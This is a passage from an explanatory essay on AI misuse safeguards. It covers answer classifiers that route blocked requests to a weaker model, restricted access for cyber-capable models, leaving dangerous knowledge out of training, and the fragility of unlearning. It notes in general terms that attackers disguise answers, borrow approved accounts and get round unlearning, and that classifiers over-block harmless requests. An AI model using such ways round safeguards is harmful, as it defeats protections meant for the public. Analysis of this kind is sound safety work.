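Screening answers with a classifier can stop even unreported jailbreaks, but attackers may disguise the answers, and the classifier will block some harmless ones. Anthropic makes these mistakes less disruptive by sending a blocked Fable 5 request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut switches to the weaker model on biology questions by about 85% in the company's tests. Many of the earlier switches were evidently unnecessary. The figure doesn't show whether jailbreaks became easier to find, which the company would have to test separately.

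Restricting access reduces the number of people who can search for jailbreaks or use them. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes a similar arrangement for GPT-5.6-Cyber, which the company trained to refuse fewer risky security requests from authorised users. Restricting access suits cybersecurity, where a request from an attacker may look exactly like one from an engineer.

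But the developer has to know who its users are. When the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it blocked everyone from using them. Attackers may also steal or borrow an approved account. Engineers without approval lose a tool that could help them fix flaws.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model goes further, because a jailbreak can't extract what the model never learned. If the bookshop's chatbot had never read the last chapter, no puzzle could make it repeat the murderer's name. It might still guess the name from the earlier chapters, and a customer could paste in the last chapter and ask for an explanation. It also couldn't discuss the ending with a customer who had finished the book. Similarly, a model trained without dangerous material might work out some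 of what is missing, attackers could supply the rest, and legitimate researchers could lose a useful assistant.

Clymer and colleagues call it an open question how well keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model works, partly because much of that knowledge also has good uses. Removing it after training, known as unlearning, can be far cheaper than training a new model on filtered data. But Clymer and colleagues describe current unlearning methods as fragile, and researchers have found ways round them. Better methods would be especially valuable for models with released weights, because users can switch off a separate filter, while this protection would be part of the model itself.
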